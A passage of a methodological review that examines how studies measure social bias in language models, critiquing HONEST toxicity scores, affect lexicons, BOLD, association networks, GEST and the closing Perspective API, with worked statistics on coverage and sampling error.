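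Touileb and Nozza also rated whole sentences with the Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in the LGBTQIA+ study. All nine Scandinavian models produced more toxic sentences about women than about men, even though men received more of the derogatory words. Martinková and colleagues did not rate whole sentences, so their finding that men fare worse in Czech and Slovak depends on the word list alone.

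They also compare their scores with the Scandinavian ones and describe the West Slavic models as up to twice as bad. They compare Czert's 13.2%, for men at K = 10, with a Danish model's 4.95%, for both sexes at K = 1. At K = 10 and for both sexes together, Czert scores about 12% and the Danish model 3.7%, a ratio of more than three. Much of this difference could come from the separately translated word lists.

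### Non-binary subjects

Martinková and colleagues also asked whether non-binary subjects get more toxic completions. In Slovak and Polish, this group has the lowest score of the four groups at every K. They suggest that the models' completions depend on the word "person" and not on "non-binary".

If this were true, non-binary subjects should score about the same as neutral ones, which also include "person". But SlovakBERT's scores at K = 20 are 2.9% for non-binary subjects and 5.4% for neutral ones, and PolBERT's are 1.8% and 4.3%. In Czech, non-binary subjects score highest of the four groups at K = 5. The models do seem to respond to the difference in wording, though grammatical gender may be part of the reason.

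These scores are based on very few sentences. The smallest number of sentences that fits all nine of the group's published scores is 19, and the next is 38. SlovakBERT's 1.1% at K = 5 is one hurtful word among 95 completions if there were 19 sentences, or two among 190 if there were 38.

One of those sentences shows how misleading the low score is. The paper prints these Slovak completions:

| Sentence | Completions |
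|---|---|
| People deserve ___ | life, respect, dignity, future, protection |
| Non-binary persons deserve ___ | punishment, jail, criticism, death, treatment |

A reader would find the second row far more hostile than most single insults. If these are the model's top five completions, the score of 1.1% means that HurtLex contains at most one of them, or two if there were 38 sentences. The other words are missing from the list because "punishment" and "criticism" are not insults in themselves. They become hostile only when a sentence says that a group of people deserves them. This example shows that a low HONEST score can't rule out that SlovakBERT is generally hostile to non-binary people, though one sentence that the authors chose as an example isn't enough to show that it is.

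### The prediction for valence, arousal and dominance

The second half of the study tests for "genderness", Martinková and colleagues' term for unnecessarily gendered or stereotyped language. They predicted that a biased model would use words with higher dominance in completions about men, because dominance is a male stereotype in West Slavic societies. They also expected higher valence and arousal in these completions, because men are stereotyped as more powerful, competent and active.

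The prediction for valence is the weakest of the three, because power and competence belong to dominance rather than valence, and many stereotypes of women, such as the caring mother, are pleasant. The study's toxicity results also complicate this prediction, since hurtful words tend to have low valence. The authors thought the models might either treat neutral and non-binary subjects like men, the grammatical default, or be unfamiliar with the wording.

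To test the prediction, they counted the share of completions rated above 0.7 on each dimension, on the lexicon's 0-to-1 scale. This is simpler than an average but loses a lot of information. A word rated 0.69 counts the same as one rated 0.05, so a model that used weak words for women and middling ones for men would show no gap.

In the valence-arousal-dominance lexicon, the English word "murderer" scores about 0.01 for valence, 0.96 for arousal and 0.65 for dominance. If the Czech entry has the same scores and the word is also in HurtLex, "My son is a murderer" counts as both hurtful and high in arousal. It does not count as high in valence or dominance, although its dominance score is well above average.

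The table gives the percentages of completions above 0.7 for valence, arousal and dominance, in that order. The paper does not state which K the percentages refer to.

| Sentences | Subjects | SlovakBERT | Czert | PolBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Men | 3.9 / 1.0 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 1.4 / 3.4 | 4.2 / 1.2 / 3.0 |
| Translated | Women | 3.6 / 0.7 / 2.1 | 4.2 / 1.0 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 1.2 / 1.9 |
| Hand-written | Men | 4.3 / 1.6 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 2.2 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 0.9 / 1.4 |
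| Hand-written | Women | 4.0 / 1.0 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 1.6 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Hand-written | Neutral | 3.7 / 1.2 / 2.4 | 3.5 / 1.2 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Hand-written | Non-binary | 3.4 / 1.7 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 1.8 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 0.3 / 0.8 |

Martinková and colleagues give the range as 0.03 to 0.043, but the lowest value in their table is 0.003. They point out that the largest differences between genders are around one percentage point, and that the three dimensions differ more from each other than the genders do. They conclude from this that the models show no bias on these dimensions.

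The comparison between dimensions doesn't support that conclusion. In the English lexicon, valence ratings are more spread out than arousal and dominance ratings, so more words score above 0.7 on valence whatever the subject. A biased model would show this difference too.

### Small gaps in the predicted direction

The dominance figures are higher for men than for women in all six combinations of model and sentence set, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The shares are low, so the relative differences are larger. In the translated sentences, highly dominant words are more than one and a half times as common for men as for women in both Slovak (3.3% and 2.1%) and Polish (3.0% and 1.9%). The valence figures are also higher for men in five of the six combinations, and the arousal figures are higher for men in five and tied in the other.

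The paper reports no significance test. If each of the six dominance gaps were equally likely to favour men or women, the probability of all six favouring men would be 1/64, or about 1.6%. But the six results are not independent, because each model appears twice and all three models use translations of the same lexicon. Counting each model once gives a probability of 1/8, so the evidence is weak.

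The size of the sample matters too. For two groups with *n* completions each and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

If the figures are for K = 20 and each gender has 375 translated sentences, or 7,500 completions, SlovakBERT's gap of 1.2 points would have a standard error of about 0.26 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. In the hand-written set, with perhaps 900 completions per group, its gap of 0.8 points would have a standard error of 0.75 points and could easily be due to chance.

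Even the first calculation is too optimistic, because it treats every completion as independent. Models will complete sentences such as "The mother dreams of being a ___" and "The woman dreams of being a ___" with many of the same words. If the 7,500 completions carried only as much information as 750 independent ones, the standard error would rise to 0.84 points and the gap would no longer be clearly larger than sampling error. A better test would compare completions about men and women within each template, then repeat the analysis many times with randomly drawn sets of templates.

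The non-binary group has the lowest share of high-valence words in all three models. This is consistent with the Slovak completions about punishment and jail, but the HONEST scores for Slovak and Polish don't show the same pattern. With only 19 or 38 sentences, the evidence is weak. Counting completions with a valence below 0.3 would be a more direct test, because the share of high-valence words does not distinguish "death" from a neutral word.

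### How many words should score above 0.7

The high-valence shares range from 1.3% to 4.3%, which is surprisingly low because far more of the words in the lexicon should pass the cut-off. The figures Dodds and colleagues report for version 1 allow a rough estimate.

Their decomposition of 20,006 terms produced singular values of 34.1, 27.2 and 13.8. The squares of these add up to about 2,093, the total variation in the ratings. Valence accounts for 44.4% of it, or 929. Dividing 929 by the 20,006 terms gives a variance of 0.046, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. The same steps give about 0.17 for both arousal and dominance.

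The average on each dimension is 0.5. A valence of 0.7 is therefore 0.2/0.22, or about 0.9 standard deviations, above the average. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, these are the shares of entries above the cut-off:

| Dimension | Standard deviation | Entries expected above 0.7 | Completions above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.22 | 18% | 1.3–4.3% |
| Arousal | 0.17 | 12% | 0.3–2.2% |
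| Dominance | 0.17 | 12% | 0.8–3.4% |

The distributions are not exactly normal, and counting the entries would be more accurate. But a somewhat different shape is unlikely to bring 18% down to 4%.

The models probably return mostly bland words, which would explain part of the shortfall, especially for arousal. This explanation is less convincing for valence, since Dodds and colleagues found that common English words lean towards the safe end of their danger axis, which is the pleasant and calm end.

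Low coverage is a more likely cause of the low valence figures. If the team divided by all completions, words missing from the lexicon counted as not above 0.7. If the lexicon covered 20% of completions, and 18% of those scored above 0.7, as in the lexicon as a whole, only 20% × 18% = 3.6% of all completions would have high valence. By this reasoning, the published figures imply coverage of roughly 7% to 24%, but this is a crude estimate, and the paper does not report the actual coverage.

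Dodds and colleagues note that the lexicon mostly leaves out names and function words, both of which can appear as completions. A lexicon can also miss inflected words. PolBERT's completions for "They changed the girl into a ___" include "gwiazdę" (star) and "księżniczkę" (princess), the accusative forms of "gwiazda" and "księżniczka", which are the forms a dictionary lists. The paper does not mention converting completions to their dictionary forms before looking them up. Without this step, a lexicon of dictionary forms would miss both words.

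Low lexicon coverage shrinks any measured gap between the groups. Suppose the lexicon covers 14% of SlovakBERT's completions in the translated sentences, equally for men and women. The shares of highly dominant words, 3.3% and 2.1%, would then correspond to 24% and 15% of the rated words, so a gap of nearly nine points among rated words would appear in the table as 1.2 points. The small differences in the study are therefore poor evidence that the models have no bias in dominance.

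### Errors in the translated lexica

Martinková and colleagues chose these two lexica partly because both exist in all three languages, and they describe easy extension by automatic translation as an advantage of the method. A native speaker checked the translations in the Czech HurtLex, and the team checked the Polish and Slovak lists by looking up the entries in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning.

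| Lexicon | Entries | Confirmed entries | Share | Share after converting to dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech HurtLex (native speaker) | 3,046 | 2,231 | 73% | – |
| Polish HurtLex (WordNet) | 3,554 | 1,468 | 41% | 47% |
| Slovak HurtLex (WordNet) | 2,232 | 644 | 29% | 36% |
| Polish VAD (WordNet) | 19,971 | 10,887 | 55% | 54% |
| Slovak VAD (WordNet) | 19,971 | 8,115 | 41% | 49% |

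According to the main text, the Czech list has 3,015 entries, which makes the share 74%. The team did not check the Czech VAD lexicon.

The figures for Polish and Slovak are probably too low, because the native speaker accepted slang, regional words and inflected forms, many of which are missing from a dictionary. The databases also differ in size. CLARIN-PL's *plWordNet* now has 191,000 Polish words, while *Slovak WordNet* is still in development and has 25,000 groups of synonyms. The paper does not name the editions it used, but a smaller database would explain at least part of the lower Slovak shares. The higher shares for VAD don't prove that its translations are better, because insults are often slang and general vocabulary is easier to find in a dictionary.

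In another respect, the check is too lenient, because it only confirms that an entry is a real word in the language. A real word can still be a wrong translation or, in HurtLex, harmless. When the Greek team also judged whether the words were offensive, fewer than a quarter of the entries remained. The share of Czech entries that are hurtful is therefore likely to be below 73%.

An entry that is not a Czech word will hardly ever match a completion, so it has little direct effect on the score, though the correct translation may be missing from the list. But a harmless Czech word on the list can match often and raise the score. A few such words could account for some of the high scores on the translated sentences, and a list of the most frequent matches would show whether they do.

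A further problem with the VAD lexicon is that its ratings are for English words. Mohammad (2025), in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, explains that the versions in other languages are Google translations, made on the assumption that most associations are similar across languages. He released improved translations in 2022 but warns that some are still wrong or merely respell the English word. Martinková and colleagues do not state whether they used the 2018 or the 2022 translations.

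Translation from English may also affect coverage differently for men and women. English uses "teacher" for both sexes, and machine translation of the word without context usually gives the masculine Czech "učitel". The Czech model's completions for "My daughter is a ___" included the feminine "učitelka" (teacher) and "zpěvačka" (singer), so these words may have no entry. "Actress" and "mother" should translate correctly because English has separate feminine words for them. The completions for "My son is a ___" were all in the masculine or dictionary form.

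If the lexicon lacks feminine forms for powerful roles such as "boss" or "champion", the table will show fewer highly dominant completions for women even if the model treats both sexes alike, so the dominance gap could come from the lexicon. Low coverage on its own would hide a real gap, so the published figures can't show whether the models associate men with power. Researchers could find out by reporting coverage for each gender, converting the completions to dictionary forms and giving masculine and feminine forms of a job title the same rating. Newer stereotype tests that include these three languages, such as *EuroGEST* (2025), use stereotypical statements instead of a translated word list.

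## Affect ratings applied to freer model text

When a model fills a single blank, each completion has one rating or none. A generated sentence has several rated words, so researchers must combine their ratings into one score to compare groups. The formula they choose can change which group seems to get the friendlier text.

### How BOLD scores a text

The prompts in *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) were meant to be closer to ordinary writing than templates are. They are the first six to nine words of 23,679 English Wikipedia sentences, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and cover 43 groups, including professions, races and religions. GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, a generative model run in three styles, continued each prompt. The team compared the results with the original Wikipedia text.

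Before scoring, they replaced names of people and groups with "Person" or "XYZ", so that the name itself could not affect the score. They rescaled the ratings for valence, arousal and dominance to run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and skipped pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. The score of a text with word ratings *w*₁ to *wₙ* is

Σ sgn(*wᵢ*) *wᵢ*² / Σ |*wᵢ*|,

where sgn(*wᵢ*) is 1 for a positive rating and −1 for a negative one. This is an average that gives strongly rated words more weight. For the ratings 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.20, but this formula gives 0.62/1.2 = 0.52. Dhamala and colleagues use the same formula for a score of how male or female a text is, and explain that the many neutral words would otherwise pull every text towards neutral.

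A neural network predicts ratings for unrated words from their vectors, which summarise how people use each word in text. This leaves few words without a rating, but the vectors can carry the stereotypes that the test is meant to detect. Dhamala and colleagues guarded against this in their gender score by using vectors with much of the gender bias removed. They don't describe doing the same for the affect ratings, or report how many of those ratings were predicted.

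### What BOLD found by group

The team classified each text as high, low or neutral on each dimension and compared the shares. These are the results for race, averaged over the five sets of model output and Wikipedia:

| Prompts about | Prompts | Negative valence | Positive valence | High dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 1,854 | 3.4% | 35.3% | 6.2% |
| European Americans | 4,839 | 2.7% | 32.2% | 5.7% |
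| Asian Americans | 861 | 1.4% | 33.1% | 5.1% |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 103 | 1.8% | 34.1% | 6.8% |

Texts about African Americans were negative more often than texts about any other group, and also positive more often. Dhamala and colleagues conclude from three other measures that there is a consistent bias against this group, but the valence ratings don't clearly support that. The gap in negative texts between African and European Americans is slightly larger in Wikipedia (about 1.0 percentage point) than in the models' output (0.6 on average), and GPT-2's texts were negative more often for European Americans.

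The gender prompts are all about actors, which keeps the profession constant. Texts about men more often had negative valence in all six sources, and more often had positive valence in five. Wikipedia had the largest gap in positive valence, at 10 percentage points. Highly dominant texts were more common for women in every source except GPT-2, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, which is the opposite of the stereotype Martinková and colleagues expected. Texts low in dominance were more common for men.

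Negative valence was more common after prompts about Islam than after prompts about Christianity in all six sources, by 0.9 to 4.5 points. Wikipedia again had the largest gap. The abstract's claim that most of the models show a larger bias than Wikipedia across all domains does not hold for these valence results.

Only differences between groups are worth interpreting, not the absolute levels, because the cut-offs apparently don't match what readers would call calm or joyful. Between 82% and 92% of the texts in the race domain counted as low in arousal, and almost none counted as high. When the same method was applied to ratings for joy, 85% of the texts about fascism counted as joyful.

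### How well BOLD agreed with people

The paper's introduction states that human ratings validated all of its measures, but the experiments it describes cover only three, which do not include the valence, arousal and dominance scores.

The closest measure is sentiment, which the team scored with VADER, a word list combined with rules for context. At least three people judged each of 1,960 texts, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.52 with VADER's scores. People agreed with 46% of VADER's negative labels, and VADER found 53% of the texts that people considered negative. The gender score that uses BOLD's weighted average had a much higher correlation with human judgments, 0.92. But words like "she" and "actress" indicate a text's gender far more reliably than single words indicate its mood, so this result is weak evidence of how well the formula measures valence.

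Lexicon scores are more reliable when averaged over many texts. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites a finding that averages over 100 or more texts can track the true course of emotions with an accuracy of at least 0.9. That finding concerns large changes over time, and a one-point gap between groups is a smaller difference. The 2024 paper also gives a score of 0 to any text with no listed emotion words. This is reasonable for its lexicon, where 0 means the emotion is absent, but on a valence scale from 0 to 1 it would rate the text as unpleasant as possible.

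### A slope in a word-association network

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, compared people with the language models Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku. They used existing data in which people saw about 12,000 cue words and gave the first three words that came to mind. Each cue appeared 100 times, for about three million responses. The models had done the same task. The researchers built a network from each set of responses, linking cues to responses, with stronger links for more frequent answers.

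They then gave one word, such as "muslim", a quantity of activation. At each step, every active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. After a set number of steps, words closely associated with "muslim" have more activation than distant ones. The team normalised these values, because well-connected words collect activation from everywhere, and fitted a line for each group:

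valence = *a* + *b* × activation.

A positive slope *b* means words closer to the group's name tend to be more pleasant. In the human network, "christian" and "buddhist" had more positive associations, and "muslim" and "atheist" more negative ones. In all three models' networks, "muslim" had positive associations. "African" had comparatively negative associations in all four networks. Associations differed by sexual orientation in the models' networks, but almost not at all in the human network. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases.

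The sexual orientation result needs some caution. Abramski and colleagues warn that "black" and "white" are also colours, but their starting word "straight" is ambiguous too, and its slope partly reflects its use to describe lines and roads.

The regression leaves out words without a valence rating, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The ratings run from 0 to 1, which suggests they come from version 1 of the NRC VAD Lexicon. That version has 20,007 terms, so it could cover at most 82% of the 24,308 words in the human network and 51% of the 38,987 in Llama 3's. The slopes for people and models may therefore be based on quite different vocabularies. Using only rated words that appear in all four networks would make the comparison fairer.

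### Change between a life story and its summary

A summary of a hard life should contain unpleasant words, so low valence in a summary is not evidence of bias. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each summary with its source. The sources were 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each wrote five summaries of every interview, and each summary was five to seven sentences long.

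If *s* is the average rating over an interview's summaries and *t* is the average rating of the interviewee's own words, the relative change is

2(*s* − *t*) / (|*s*| + |*t*|).

A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 gives 0.12/1.26, or about 10%. The result depends on where zero falls on the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same two ratings are 0.20 and 0.32, and the change is 46%.

Summaries raised valence more for white men than for other groups. The two Llama models raised dominance most for Black men, but competence, measured separately with word vectors, increased most for white men. This is a good reason not to treat dominance and competence as the same thing. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the significant shifts were small.

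Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They often found that the models had left out or played down painful events, such as the death of a brother. Omissions like these could raise a summary's valence even if the model described nothing in warmer words.

The paper doesn't explain how it treats words without a rating. This could matter a lot here, because speech is full of fillers and function words, while a summary is dense with content words. Suppose the lexicon covers 30% of the words in a transcript and 50% of those in its summary, and the rated words average 0.60 in both. The averages are equal if unrated words are left out, but counting those words as zero gives 0.18 for the transcript and 0.30 for the summary, an apparent increase of about 67%. Subbiah and colleagues themselves suggest that greater information density may explain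 why most scores rose.

### Valence inside the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, measured valence in models' internal vectors rather than in their output. They gave four models descriptions of a person with twelve attributes, such as young or old and white or black, and took each model's vector for the word "person". They then found the direction that best separates 25 pleasant words (such as "sunrise") from 25 unpleasant ones (such as "poison"), and measured valence as how far the "person" vector points in that direction.

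The method doesn't need ratings for output words, so lexicon coverage is not an issue. Human ratings served only to check the method, and correlated with the models' values at 0.75 to 0.87. The check used words chosen for being high or low in pleasantness, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar method on 44,728 words from the NRC VAD Lexicon and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence. Arousal was harder to recover, probably because it depends more on context.

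Zhang and colleagues measured bias as the variance of these values across all the descriptions. When they asked the models to check their understanding for stereotypes, the variance fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. They also took the difference in averages between two opposing groups, such as white and black, and divided it by the standard deviation. This second measure improved in only 53% to 70% of cases.

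The two results are compatible. If a prompt halved every difference in valence, the variance would fall by 75%, but the second measure would stay the same because its numerator and denominator would both halve. Some of the large reduction may therefore come from the model's values moving closer together overall, with the groups staying in much the same order.

The attributes also include "stupid", "ignorant" and "destitute". These words are unpleasant no matter who they describe, so we should expect some variation in valence even from an unprejudiced reader. Results for race or religion are easier to interpret as bias.

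### One word list, different rankings

The following invented example shows how much the choice of summary matters. A model writes summaries of texts about two groups, and each group's summaries contain ten rated words:

| Word | Valence | Times used for group A | Times used for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hero | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| friend | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| worker | 0.6 | 1 | 8 |
| victim | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
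| killer | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the source texts had an average valence of 0.50 for group A and 0.62 for group B. The regression replaces activation with the number of times a word appears.

| Method | Group A | Group B | More favourable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.58 | B |
| Share above 0.7 | 50% | 10% | A |
| Share below 0.3 | 40% | 10% | B |
| BOLD's weighted average | 0.14 | 0.11 | A |
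| Regression slope | 0.067 | 0.013 | A |
| Relative change from source | +11% | −7% | A |

Group A's completions mention heroes and killers, while group B's mention mostly workers, plus one friend and one victim. Group A's high and low ratings cancel out in the mean. The share of ratings above 0.7, which Martinková and colleagues used, includes the heroes but doesn't distinguish killers from workers. BOLD's formula gives the workers little weight, so group B's score depends largely on the friend and the victim.

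The slope is the covariance between valence and word count divided by the variance of the counts. B has the higher covariance, in line with its higher mean, but one word makes up most of B's counts, so they vary far more and the slope favours A. A steep slope therefore doesn't imply that a group's words are more pleasant on average. The change from the source depends on the starting point, and swapping the two source averages would make it favour B.

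*Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* mentions averaging positive and negative words separately instead of reporting a single mean. Reporting the mean with the shares at both ends of the scale would serve a similar purpose and reveal a pattern like the one BOLD found for African Americans. For summaries and translations, the change from the source is more informative than any of these measures alone, because it accounts for the text the model was given.

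### Reporting the match rate

Each of these methods is easier to judge if researchers report how many words the lexicon covered, as Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) do in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. They showed models images of the same person in different religious, national and economic settings, asked what values the person held, and looked up the answers in a lexicon of words for warmth and competence.

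Of 590,352 distinct answers, 229,489 (38.9%) contained at least one listed word. Distinct answers were counted separately for each combination of model, setting and type of value. Coverage was 38% to 40% for religion, nationality and income, but ranged from 26.7% to 76.4% across individual combinations.

Readers can use these figures to work out how much the unmatched answers could matter. Suppose 70% of the matched answers express warmth. With 38.9% coverage, those make up 27% of all answers, so the true share of warm answers could be between 27%, if none of the unmatched answers is warm, and 88%, if all of them are. The extremes are unlikely, but the unmatched answers could easily produce a gap of a few points between two settings.

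### Language models as raters

Some recent studies avoid the coverage problem by having a language model rate whole texts. *REGARD* (2026) used one model to rate the output of 19 others about 500 targets. Average valence ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 and arousal from 0.34 to 0.58, so the models differed more in how intensely they wrote than in how favourably.

*VIBE* (2026) gives some reason to doubt such arousal scores. When two models rated the same 13,065 outputs, their ratings correlated at 0.95 for valence, but only 0.57 for dominance and 0.42 for arousal. Human raters also agreed least on arousal. Still, by the main rating model's scores, about 43% of the outputs with near-neutral valence carried some signal of arousal or dominance that a test of valence alone would miss.

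## Checking lexicon scores against other measures and reworded templates

A word list and a classifier that rates whole sentences can give different results for which sex a model treats worse. Touileb and Nozza found this with nine Danish, Norwegian and Swedish models. Results can also change when researchers reword the templates or choose a different K, so they should estimate the uncertainty of any gap between the scores for women and men.

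### Nine Scandinavian models, two measures

For the Scandinavian sentences, a native speaker of Norwegian wrote Norwegian, Danish and Swedish versions of the HONEST templates, and speakers of Danish and Swedish then corrected the versions in their languages. The paper reports a total of 750 sentences, but its percentages fit about 650 per language. For Norwegian, they fit 285 sentences about women and 360 about men, which would come from combining 15 templates with 19 female and 24 male identity terms.

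Touileb and Nozza looked up the top 20 completions in HurtLex. They also counted toxic sentences with the Perspective API, using the same cut-off for attacks on identity as the LGBTQIA+ study. The HurtLex columns below show averages over 12 categories of hurtful words.

| Model | HurtLex, women | HurtLex, men | Toxic, women | Toxic, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 4.26% | 4.28% | 2.77% | 1.20% |
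| NorBERT2 | 2.28% | 2.57% | 2.63% | 0.96% |
| NB-BERT | 1.17% | 1.15% | 1.93% | 0.51% |
| NB-BERT Large | 2.54% | 3.12% | 3.07% | 0.57% |
| SwedishBERT | 3.94% | 3.86% | 2.21% | 0.51% |
| SwedishBERT2 | 0.83% | 0.72% | 1.10% | 0.05% |
| SwedishMegatron | 3.94% | 3.74% | 2.12% | 0.61% |
| DanishBERT | 5.47% | 4.16% | 3.23% | 0.74% |
| DanishRoBERTa | 0.14% | 0.20% | 1.88% | 0.45% |

By the HurtLex averages, five models are worse for women and four for men, mostly by small margins. The classifier found more toxic sentences about women than about men for all nine. NorBERT's HurtLex averages are about the same for both genders, but it produced more than twice as many toxic sentences about women as about men. NB-BERT Large used more hurtful words for men, but produced five times as many toxic sentences about women as about men.

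Both pairs of columns are easy to misread. The HurtLex figures have a units problem like the one in the original HONEST paper. They are consistent with the overall scores if each category figure is the number of hurtful words per 100 sentences, with 20 completions per sentence. NorBERT's average of 4.26 for women across the 12 categories then means 12 × 4.26 = 51 hurtful words among 2,000 completions, or 2.6%, which agrees with its overall HONEST score of 2.58%. The paper also reports that the two most common categories make up 12.37% and 9.26% of completions, which is impossible because no model's overall score at K = 20 is above 3.4%. The correct shares are probably about 0.6% and 0.5%.

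The toxicity figures for women and men add up to the total, so they are shares of all sentences. The Norwegian set has fewer sentences about women, so these figures understate the gap between the two groups. Dividing each figure by that group's share of the sentences gives NorBERT a toxicity rate of roughly 6.3% for sentences about women and 2.2% for those about men.

### Why the two measures disagree

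As with the Spanish model BETO, similar totals can be made up of different kinds of insult. For every 100 sentences, NB-BERT Large produced 19 general derogatory words about men and only 3 about women. It produced more words related to prostitution about women than about men (11 compared with 7.5), and more words for female genitalia (3.5 compared with 0.3). HurtLex counts all of these equally. A classifier for attacks on identity could reasonably score a sexual slur against women higher than a general insult to a man.

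As in the LGBTQIA+ study, the classifier can also catch sentences that contain no insult, such as "the women worked as slaves". But some of its extra flags for women are suspicious. SwedishBERT2 and DanishRoBERTa score near zero on HurtLex because, unlike the other models, they returned mostly punctuation. Only 0.12% of DanishRoBERTa's completions were in HurtLex, yet the classifier flagged 2.34% of its sentences, almost as many as for NB-BERT. Four times as many of the flagged sentences were about women as about men.

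If most of the completions were punctuation, insults are unlikely to explain this gap. The classifier may give sentences about women higher scores whatever the completion, or the translation program may have added a word where the model supplied none. Scoring each sentence again with the subject swapped, for example "the man worked as a slave", would show how much the subject alone affects the score. Human ratings of a few hundred sentences would be better still, but the study has none.

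The agreement in direction across all nine models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models completed closely related sentences and the same classifier evaluated all the completions.

### The check on Swedish translations

The Perspective API supports Swedish but not Danish or Norwegian, so Touileb and Nozza translated the completed sentences into English with Meta's No Language Left Behind system. To test this approach, they scored SwedishBERT's sentences in both Swedish and English. The results agreed for 96.84% of the sentences and differed for 104.

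The researchers read all 104. Five were real translation errors and seven were acceptable ones, such as "your uncles" for "the uncles". The other 92 were correct translations that the classifier classified differently in the two languages. The Swedish version seemed less likely to flag sentences. For instance, it missed the sentence about slaves, which the English version flagged.

The check mainly shows that the classifier's threshold is not equivalent across languages, though the team took the low number of translation errors as support for using English throughout. Agreement of 96.84% is not impressive when the English version flagged only 2.72% of SwedishBERT's sentences overall. If the rate was similar in the sample, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the English version about 97.3% of the time.

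### The end of the Perspective API

The Perspective API, operated by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is still running in early December 2026 but will close on 31 December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the last month for new usage requests and offers no help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and describes several problems that affect comparisons between groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, so outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their causes.

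Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a large set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. Rerunning the Scandinavian study before the shutdown might therefore not reproduce its figures, even with the same sentences.

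Hartmann and colleagues have saved the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores are useful for checking old results but don't cover new completions. Detoxify, the most common open replacement, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect much the same idea of toxicity. For new studies, Hartmann's team recommends human labels where possible, or classifiers that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version.

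### Testing specific stereotypes with GEST

Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) created the GEST dataset, described in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, to test for stereotypes that are not insults, such as the idea that men are leaders. It covers seven stereotypes about women and nine about men, which the team chose with the help of five gender experts. Professional translators wrote the 3,565 English sentences, and the team checked each one.

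The sentences are neutral in English but reveal the speaker's gender in Slavic languages. "I am emotional" is "Som emotívny" in Slovak if the speaker is a man and "Som emotívna" if the speaker is a woman. The researchers hide the last word and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two forms:

*r* = P(masculine form) / P(feminine form).

They take the geometric mean of *r* over the sentences for each stereotype, then average these means over the male stereotypes to get *q*ₘ and over the female stereotypes to get *q*f. The final score is *q*ₘ / *q*f. If a model favours masculine forms regardless of the stereotype, *q*ₘ and *q*f are both high and the score stays at 1. A score above 1 means that the model favours the masculine form more strongly in sentences that fit male stereotypes than in those that fit female ones.

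Pikuliak and colleagues tested five multilingual masked models in nine Slavic languages, including Czech, Slovak and Polish. The average values were 1.47 for male stereotypes and 1.20 for female ones, a ratio of about 1.2. Four of the five models leaned towards the stereotypes. Multilingual BERT had a low score and in some languages leaned the other way. The researchers suggest this may be because it was trained only on Wikipedia. A model that predicts Slavic words poorly could also show little preference between two forms.

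The results were consistent across languages for the other four models. Sentences about beauty were among the most feminine, and sentences about leadership and professionalism among the most masculine. The models reversed the stereotype that men are sexual, linking such sentences to women. The team's explanation is that texts often sexualise women.

In English, GEST scores had a correlation of 0.95 across 11 masked models with scores on WinoBias, which tests stereotypes about occupations. This supports the method, but models may partly react to a sentence's topic instead of its meaning. In 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but mention family, the Slavic average was 1.27, closer to the average for female stereotypes (1.20) than for male ones (1.47). Negation causes a similar problem, as in "I did not let my emotions take over", which fits a male stereotype but is about emotions.

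### What GEST detects that affect ratings miss

GEST starts with a stereotype and measures which gender the model prefers, while a lexicon test starts with a gender and rates the words the model returns. The difference matters most for pleasant stereotypes. If a model often described women as beautiful and neat, a valence test would record the high valence of those words as favourable treatment, but GEST would record two specific stereotypes.

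Affect ratings should be better at detecting stereotypes about power. Words such as "leader" and "strong" are likely to have high dominance ratings, so a model that used them more for men should produce a dominance gap. *EuroGEST*, which extended the dataset to 30 languages, found that being leaders and being strong were among the strongest male stereotypes, while the stereotype that women are weak was neutral or reversed in most languages. If completions follow the same pattern, a dominance gap would come more from high-dominance words for men than from low-dominance words for women.

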